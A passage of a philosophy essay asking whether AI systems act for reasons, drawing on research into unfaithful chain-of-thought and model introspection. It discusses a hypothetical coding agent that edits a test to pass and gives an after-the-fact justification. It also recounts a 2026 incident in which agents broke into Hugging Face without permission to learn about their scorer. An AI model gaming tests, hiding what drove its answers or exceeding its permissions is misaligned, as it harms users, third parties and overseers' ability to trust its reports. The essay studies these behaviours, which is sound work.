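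Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the greatest threat, because a small change in wording can make a language model behave very differently. Suppose the coding agent edits the test when the programmer writes "make the tests pass", but repairs the program when she writes "get the tests passing". If the agent had one stable goal, it's hard to see why the wording should matter. In reply, they suggest that either each session produces a different agent with its own goals, or one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. Pleasing the user explains the edited test only if the agent expected the programmer not to look at it. We could check this by telling the agent that she will review every change.

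Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more confident about systems that keep records of what they observe and plan. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each character is a language model with a written memory. One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the others, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, these conversations would have had little in common.

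Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on many theories, a sentence in such a system's memory can be a belief or a desire if it affects the system's behaviour in the right way. A line in the coding agent's notes reading "change the expected value to 100" could then be an intention. But if the agent would have made the same edit with the line deleted, the line only described what the agent was about to do.

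An intention also has to settle what the agent will do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that someone who intends to do something doesn't keep reconsidering whether to do it, and works out how. Suppose the test file is read-only. An agent that was settled on editing it might look for a way to change the file's permissions, while one that had merely produced a likely next command might give up on the edit. Iwan Williams's question whether language models have "intention-like" representations is about states that play this sort of role, which even a system very unlike a person might have.

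### Can the agent intend the programmer to believe something?

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, also published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2026, takes no stand on whether language models have intentions in general. He argues that they can't have intentions about mental states. If so, the coding agent could not have intended the programmer to believe that the program works. His argument has four main steps:

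1. A system that learns only from statistical patterns, without any causal assumptions to start from, can't come to understand causes.
2. Language models learn in this way.
3. Understanding beliefs and other mental states takes a theory of what causes them and what they cause.
4. So language models don't understand beliefs, and can't intend to produce them.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, where rain was 71 percent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The researchers who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. The correlation alone is consistent with both this explanation and the hypothesis that prayer causes rain. To find out which is right, someone would have to intervene, for instance by praying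 when there was no drought.

Tiehen accepts that a system with no grasp of causation can't intend to *cause* anything. His premises therefore imply, beyond his main conclusion, that the coding agent couldn't have intended to cause the tests to pass.

Language models do well on many tests of whether they understand other minds. Some tests ask about nested thoughts, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, which is nested three deep. In one study Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93 percent of questions about thoughts nested six deep, while people correctly answered 82 percent. Tiehen argues that the models may have learned how words like "believe" go together without understanding the mental states those words stand for.

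A better reply, at least for coding agents, is to question the second step. A coding agent changes a file, runs the tests and sees what happens, which is an intervention. If its developers also trained it on the results of such attempts, its training included more than passive correlations. Ward and colleagues cite Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that a system must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well enough to a wide range of changes. Experiments can measure how well coding agents adapt. Pearl could say that the agent still needs to assume that its own actions are interventions, but developers might build in that assumption. This reply works better for what an agent learns about files than for what it learns about people's beliefs, since it can try out thousands of edits but may rarely find out what a programmer came to believe.

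### Whether sampling rules out reasons

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide what language models produce. His conclusion is that they aren't morally responsible for anything, which he argues for as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
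3. Language models have neither of these features.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

The third step is the controversial one. Keshet compares a language model to a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one, often partly at random. Keshet thinks nothing in this process amounts to weighing alternatives or endorsing one. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

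Randomness isn't choice. But if we removed the randomness by always picking the most probable piece of text, the agent might still edit the test, and it would be just as unclear whether it did so for a reason. More generally, a description of how a system works at one level doesn't rule out reasons at another. Neurons activate when certain conditions are met, but the tenant can still have left because of the fire.

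Keshet also relies on the claim that models learn by predicting human text and don't sample their own outputs during training. This is true of the first stage of training, but in reinforcement learning a model produces its own outputs and developers adjust it according to how good those outputs are. The results of a model's outputs therefore help explain what it later does, though this doesn't show that the model understands reasons.

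In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) adopts a less demanding standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A system is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. The coding agent might meet this standard if it would leave the test alone on learning that customers had been overcharged. Sekatskaya thinks current models already show some responsiveness of this kind, for example when someone asks for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel and they have to balance honesty against helpfulness.

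Keshet considers a similar view and replies that responsiveness to reasons also requires recognising them as reasons and regarding one's actions as one's own. This brings him close to strength four. A critic can agree that the coding agent isn't morally responsible for the edit and still think it made the edit for a reason. Many people think the same about a dog that steals a sausage.

A system can track what a programmer wants without wanting anything itself, so Sekatskaya is too quick to ask why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. The edited test also suggests that responding to an instruction is different from responding to the reason behind it. The programmer wanted the tests to pass because she needed correct invoices, and the agent did nothing to make them correct.

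### An agent that can discuss reasons but has no needs

If someone asks the coding agent whether saving effort is a good enough reason to edit a test, it may well say no and explain why, which no rabbit can do. People who can state reasons can normally also have them, so it seemed natural to put stating reasons at the top of the five strengths. But a language model might be able to state reasons without having any, since it can also explain why Othello killed Desdemona or invent reasons for something nobody did. Experiments are needed to find out whether its explanations of its own behaviour are accurate.

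McDowell's conditions concern people and animals, so applying them to a language model is an extrapolation. A language model can at least generate the question of whether a reason is good enough, along with a sensible answer. But McDowell holds that conceptual capacities are also at work in perception, and a model trained only on text about cats has never perceived one.

One could reply that this matters less for a coding agent, because the test file is itself text and seeing it would tell the agent nothing more about the number 90. McDowell could answer that a person who reads a file sees it, and that receiving the same characters as input isn't yet an experience of anything. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that language models are causally connected to cats through what people have written about them, and that some models also process images. This helps to show that a model can represent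 cats, but not that it has experiences that give it reasons, which is McDowell's concern.

A language model also lacks the animal life that reason is supposed to transform. A gap in a hedge can be a way out for a fox or a farmer because either may need to escape. A language model can discuss hedges, but no gap has ever been a way out for it. McDowell's contrast between rational and non-rational animals leaves no obvious place for a language model. His followers could deny that it responds to reasons at all, or they could substantially change the view by accepting a kind of rationality that doesn't transform an animal's life.

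Korsgaard's view is similarly difficult to extend to AI. She thinks a person can notice an inclination, step back from it and ask whether to act on it. The coding agent's trained tendency to edit tests might count as an inclination, and the agent could write, "Editing the test would be quicker, but it wouldn't fix the bug." If writing this made it more likely to repair the program, the tendency would no longer determine what the agent did. But an antelope's inclinations serve its own good, and it isn't clear that anything is good or bad for a coding agent. If nothing is, the reasons for what it does may belong to the programmer, much as the reason for installing a sprinkler belongs to the landlord. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would dispute this, since they think some existing AI systems may have desires and that satisfying them may be good for those systems.

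Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make a related argument in *Transforming Agency* without relying on McDowell or Korsgaard. Starting from theories on which minds depend on living bodies, they argue that a language model is "a library-that-talks" rather than an autonomous agent. On their view, a living thing has goals of its own because it keeps itself going by its own activity, whereas a language model isn't a product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own goals.

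A sheepdog might seem to be a counterexample, because breeders gave it the urge to herd. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the dog still has to eat and avoid injury, so what happens matters to it independently of its breeders. That distinguishes the dog from the coding agent, but it is less obvious that the difference bears on every reason. A dying woman who leaves her money to a hospital isn't trying to keep herself alive, and she can explain exactly why she is doing it. Perhaps only a living thing could have come to care about a hospital, but that would need a further argument.

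### Doing the right thing for the right reason

In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even a machine that always did the right thing couldn't do it for the right reasons. Acting for a reason takes a belief and a desire on one view, and the ability to treat a consideration as a reason on another. They think machines meet neither requirement, and that this counts against letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules of war but is unmoved by the harm he does.

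Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote before today's language models existed, and philosophers such as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini now dispute the claim that machines can't have beliefs and desires. The claim that machines can't treat a consideration as a reason is harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about what this requires even in people. One can also question the comparison with the soldier. We expect people to have a concern for others that a sociopath lacks, but we don't object to a sprinkler for lacking it because nobody expects it to have any. Still, a sprinkler doesn't decide whom to kill, and someone could reasonably think that an agent that can appreciate what is at stake should make that decision.

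Suppose the coding agent had repaired the invoicing program instead of editing the test. It might have done so because customers would otherwise pay too much, or only because it expected the programmer to check its work. To find out which, we could tell it in one trial that the program will never send a real invoice, and in another that nobody will check the work, and see in which case it edits the test instead.

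## Whether an AI system's stated reasons are the ones it acts on

Suppose the programmer finds the edited test and asks the coding agent why it changed the 90 to 100. The agent might answer that the test was out of date, since the program returns 100. Someone could edit a test for that reason, but it is the agent's motivating reason only if it explains the edit. If the agent was just taking the quickest way to make the test pass, it came up with this justification afterwards and did not act on it.

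People also sometimes explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the one furthest to the right, but never mentioned its position when they explained their choice. A language model can give a plausible reason for almost anything, so a plausible answer doesn't show that it has reached strength five, which requires it to state the reason it acted on.

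### Hints that change the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer, researchers can plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. For example, they gave models sample questions whose answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) explains that these features affected the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

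In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When training with rewards led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

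Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each of six hints that suggested the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table covers the five text hints, which influenced the models 10,276 times.

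| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, but individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the judge was more lenient. These percentages clearly depend a lot on the method, but by either of Young's measures, models fairly often left out something that had apparently changed their answer.

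Some things that change a model's answer couldn't be its reasons for giving it. A professor's opinion could be a reason, because it is evidence, and a model might follow it as a patient follows a doctor's advice. If the model then justifies its answer only with facts about chemistry, it has left out a motivating reason. But Young's sixth hint only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. Being at the top doesn't count in favour of an answer, so any effect it had was more like that of the childhood fire that left the tenant nervous. A model that was influenced by the position but doesn't mention it has left out a cause of its answer, as the shoppers did, but it isn't necessarily wrong about its reasons.

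These tests bear on strength five. A model that never mentions the professor could still reach strength two, which doesn't require a rat to report why it presses a lever. Some of the switches may also have had a cause other than the hint, since each model answered once with each hint and almost any change to a question's wording can change a model's answer. In those cases, the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

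Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, models referred to the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 93 percent of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But final answers are often short, and people answering multiple-choice questions rarely list everything that influenced them. A keyword match also doesn't establish that a model reported the hint's influence, since "the professor is wrong" would count as a match. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), therefore distinguishes acknowledging a hint in this sense from accurately reporting what influenced the answer.

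### Whether the written reasoning does any work

A model can also write down a consideration that makes no difference to its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how probable each answer was after every step of a model's reasoning. The model often settled on an answer in a single step, well before it stopped reasoning, and the later steps did not change the answer's probability. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55 percent and hardly affected performance.

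We would expect this both if the later steps were only for show and if the model was checking its answer and finding nothing wrong. An accountant who adds up a column twice usually gets the same total, and the second addition can still be a real check. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases in which the model first settles on a wrong answer and the later steps should reveal the mistake.

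*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenters put a mistake in one step of the model's written reasoning, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, it apparently didn't depend on that step. How much the written steps matter depends on how hard the task is. This seems reasonable, since a model may be able to do an easy sum without writing anything down. But a model might correct the planted mistake, and its answer would then stay the same because the step had affected its reasoning.

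Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified concepts that were active inside a model both when it reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They then removed these concepts and measured how much less probable the answer became. Some concepts whose removal made the answer less probable didn't appear in the written reasoning. That makes the reasoning incomplete, though not necessarily false. People don't mention everything that affects their conclusions either.

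Even if the written steps produce the answer, they may not be reasons for it. In Boghossian's example of the depressed man, one thought produces another without being a reason for it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that the case for saying language models reason is weak if reasoning requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion. They add that models can perform better after training on written reasoning that is invalid or even nonsensical. So the steps can help a model reach the right answer without supporting that answer.

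On a less demanding account of reasoning, Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes that depend on particular contents from those that work the same way whatever the content. A model that continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may have learned only that phrase, whereas one that goes from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", whatever P and Q are, has something more like a rule of inference. Millière and Buckner describe a small model that learned to trace the value of any variable in a computer program using the same mechanism. Larger models also seem to have a general mechanism for some logical arguments, but the subject matter can override it. For example, a model may reject a valid argument because its conclusion is false. These findings fit Hurley's suggestion that an agent can reason well in some contexts and not in others. They are some evidence of the recombining that strength three requires,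 but they don't show that a model takes anything to be a reason.

### What would have changed the answer

Planted hints are rather artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for odd behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary requests. They guess at a cause, edit the request to test that guess, and have the model answer it many more times. In one case, a model called Gemma was explaining code that included a function, randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the arithmetic gives 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two numbers a and b.

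So the names caused the mistake. They could have been Gemma's reason for it, because calling two numbers max and min is some evidence that they are the ends of a range. Or the names may just have triggered a familiar description, as heat triggers the sprinkler. Renaming the numbers would prevent the mistake either way.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to predict such results about themselves. They showed a model its own answer and a possible edit to the request, and asked whether the edit would change what it had done. After training on the results of earlier experiments, models got much better at this, even when the edit involved planted hints, which hadn't been part of the training. But in a further test, the researchers trained two small models on the same information about how one of them behaves, and the other predicted that behaviour just as well. The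 same happened when the models swapped roles. If a model had inside knowledge of its reasons, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than an outsider could. Earlier studies disagree about whether models have such an advantage, and larger models might do better.

Asking models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. Even after training, their explanations often included confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong.

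People generally assume they can say why they did something without first studying their own behaviour. A model without this ability might still act for reasons at strength two, but it would have to infer those reasons from its behaviour, as a biographer does with a subject, and its account could be convincing but wrong.

### A rhyme word chosen in advance

Finding a model's plan before the model says anything about it would be useful. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit", and the line it then wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a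 line that led up to "green".

This is quite good evidence of strength two. The representation was there before the model wrote the line, and changing it also changed the earlier words that led to the rhyme. Bratman thought that someone who intends an end works out the means to it, and the model seems to have done something similar. One could object that the representation was only a prediction, since a listener who hears the first line might also expect "rabbit" without intending anything. But the model's representation affected the whole line, while a listener's expectation doesn't affect how the poet gets to the rhyme.

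The experiment doesn't establish why the model chose "rabbit". If its reason was that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", it should stop planning the line around that word when someone asks for a poem that doesn't rhyme. If it still planned the line around "rabbit", rhyming would look more like a habit. Even a model that passed this test might not take the rhyme to count in favour of the word, as strength four requires.

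Millière and Buckner mention other evidence of looking ahead. A model that learned chess represents moves several turns in advance, and some language models seem to anticipate words they will produce later. They also explain why it matters that the Anthropic researchers altered the representation rather than only detecting it. Researchers may be able to tell from a model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, even if the model doesn't use that information. If removing the information makes the model choose the wrong verb form, the model was using it.

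The same method can help to show that a model has made a mistake. Suppose it writes "the dog bark", and its internal activity represents the subject as plural. If changing only that representation to singular makes it write "the dog barks", then the model apparently got the verb wrong because it misrepresented the subject. Malcolm's dog barks up the wrong tree for a similar reason, but we have to infer the misrepresentation from what the dog does.

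Just reading a model's internal activity can be much less informative. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and asked it to predict which edits to a request would change that model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually revealed both the relevant feature of the request and the behaviour, but rarely showed that the feature caused the behaviour. Similarly, we might know that the tenant was thinking about both the fire and her film when she left, without knowing which was her reason for leaving.

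### Whether a model can report what is going on inside it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect their own internal states. He inserted a representation of a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it detected an unusual thought. The best model detected and identified the concept only about a fifth of the time. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the ability as limited, highly unreliable and dependent on context.

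Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intention more directly. He inserted an out-of-place word as the model's answer, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Models tended to deny it. But if he had also inserted a representation of the word into their earlier activity, they were more likely to accept the word as intended. This suggests that a model can consult its own earlier states when it reports an intention, and doesn't just judge how sensible the word looks. However, the inserted representation might have made the word seem to fit the conversation better. And if the model was consulting its earlier states, Lindsey had tricked it into claiming an intention that it never formed by itself.

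Researchers also disagree about what introspection is. Fenoglio lists three proposals: a report must be caused by the state it describes, it must draw on something outsiders can't access, or it need only be reliable. Lindsey's experiments address the first proposal, and Karvonen and colleagues' comparison between models addresses the second.

Fenoglio himself thinks no experiment of this kind could show that a model gives reasons in the full sense. In his view, someone who gives a reason makes a commitment that others can challenge and hold her to, and a language model has no standing in that practice, however accurately it describes itself. Keil says something similar about animals. But we can ask whether a stated reason is accurate without asking whether the speaker is answerable for it. A three-year-old who says she took a biscuit because she was hungry may be right, even if nobody would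 hold her responsible as they would an adult.

### Distrusting a source

Melis and Monsó thought that an animal could show reflection by distrusting a source that had proved unreliable. Young's hint about the Stanford professor does not test this in language models, because the professor has excellent credentials and no history of mistakes. A model that rejects his answer may only have worked out that the answer is wrong.

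Young's experiment would be easy to turn into a better test. Suppose a model answers B without a hint and C when a professor recommends C. The experimenter then adds that the professor chose his answer by rolling a die. This undermines his recommendation, but it isn't evidence against C. So the model should go back to B about as often as it chose B without the hint. If C had been the model's own answer, it should stick with C. A model that avoided C in both cases would be treating the die roll as evidence that C was false.

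This test measures something similar to the animal experiments, with one advantage. Dogs had to learn from disappointment that a person was unreliable, which could have produced a mere association. An experimenter can tell a model about the die, so past disappointments can't explain its response. But a model has also learned from many stories, trials and news reports in which people ignore unreliable witnesses, and it might be continuing that pattern without assessing anyone's reliability. Niederl and Virányi's problem about how the animal learned therefore also applies to models in a different form, and it is harder to control for because nobody can train a language model without stories.

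One could make the test less familiar by giving the model a long record, without comment, of what two informants had said about one subject, and then having the informants disagree about another. This is closer to the experiment in which dogs, pigs and two-year-olds watched two people point out rewards in changing ways. If the model immediately preferred the more reliable informant, that would be fair evidence of the kind of responsiveness that Melis and Monsó describe, and so of a modest version of strength four.

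Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a model did disregard a source. It used a calculator that gave the wrong result, and it reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The proposed explanation is that it had already worked out the sum and trusted its own result more. If so, it had overriding evidence against that one result, but we can't conclude that it thought the calculator was unreliable in general. There would be better evidence of that if the model then refused to rely on the calculator for a sum it couldn't do itself. The case is also another example of an answer that leaves out part of how the model reached it.

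### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the automated system that would grade their work, and that stealing the answers to their tasks seemed to be a less important motive (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

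The investigators had other AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label their apparent motives. Of the 100, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Since most agents expressed both of the main motives, these numbers don't show which one they acted on. This is Davidson's problem of the agent who has two reasons and acts on only one. The labeling agents also judged which motive was primary, and chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. But Wijk and colleagues say the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might want to see earlier attempts to learn about the scorer.

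The agents' situation supports the same conclusion without relying as much on their words. Many of them were correctly confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a solution. They had also found a way to produce the result the scorer would look for, but believed it would check how they had got it. They lacked information about the scorer. Before the attack, they had tried several other ways to get it, and Hurley would expect this kind of flexibility from an agent with a goal. The agents' interest in the attack fell when it revealed little about the scorer, although many of them had also stopped running by then.

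All this makes it reasonable to attribute the motive to them at strength two, but with caution. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. These AI agents also ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some faked records of an agent's actions, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. The attacking agents didn't seem to be trying to disguise their written reasoning, which makes deliberate deception less likely. Their reasoning could still be inaccurate, just as the stocking shoppers gave wrong explanations without trying to deceive anyone.

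The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. Otherwise, they might have put new agents in the same position and given them a full description of the scorer at the start. The agents would then have had much less reason to attack anyone if their main aim was to understand the scorer, but as much reason as before if their aim was to get solutions.

Some of the agents also seemed to weigh reasons against each other. One considered an experiment on the scorer that might have interfered with its own grade. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of doing harm, and cancelled it. Another thought of emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents for their views. One objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the agent that had suggested it dropped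 the idea. In both cases the reasoning came before the decision and fits it, so it is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives later when asked. One would expect such behaviour at strength four, though either agent might have decided the same way without writing its reasoning down.

Agents also often wrote that they didn't have permission for the attack, but joined in anyway. One justified this by saying that its task was impossible and that other agents were taking part. It may have recognised a reason against the attack and let other considerations outweigh it, as people often do. Or it may have written the objection because such objections are common in the text it learned from, without recognising any reason against the attack.
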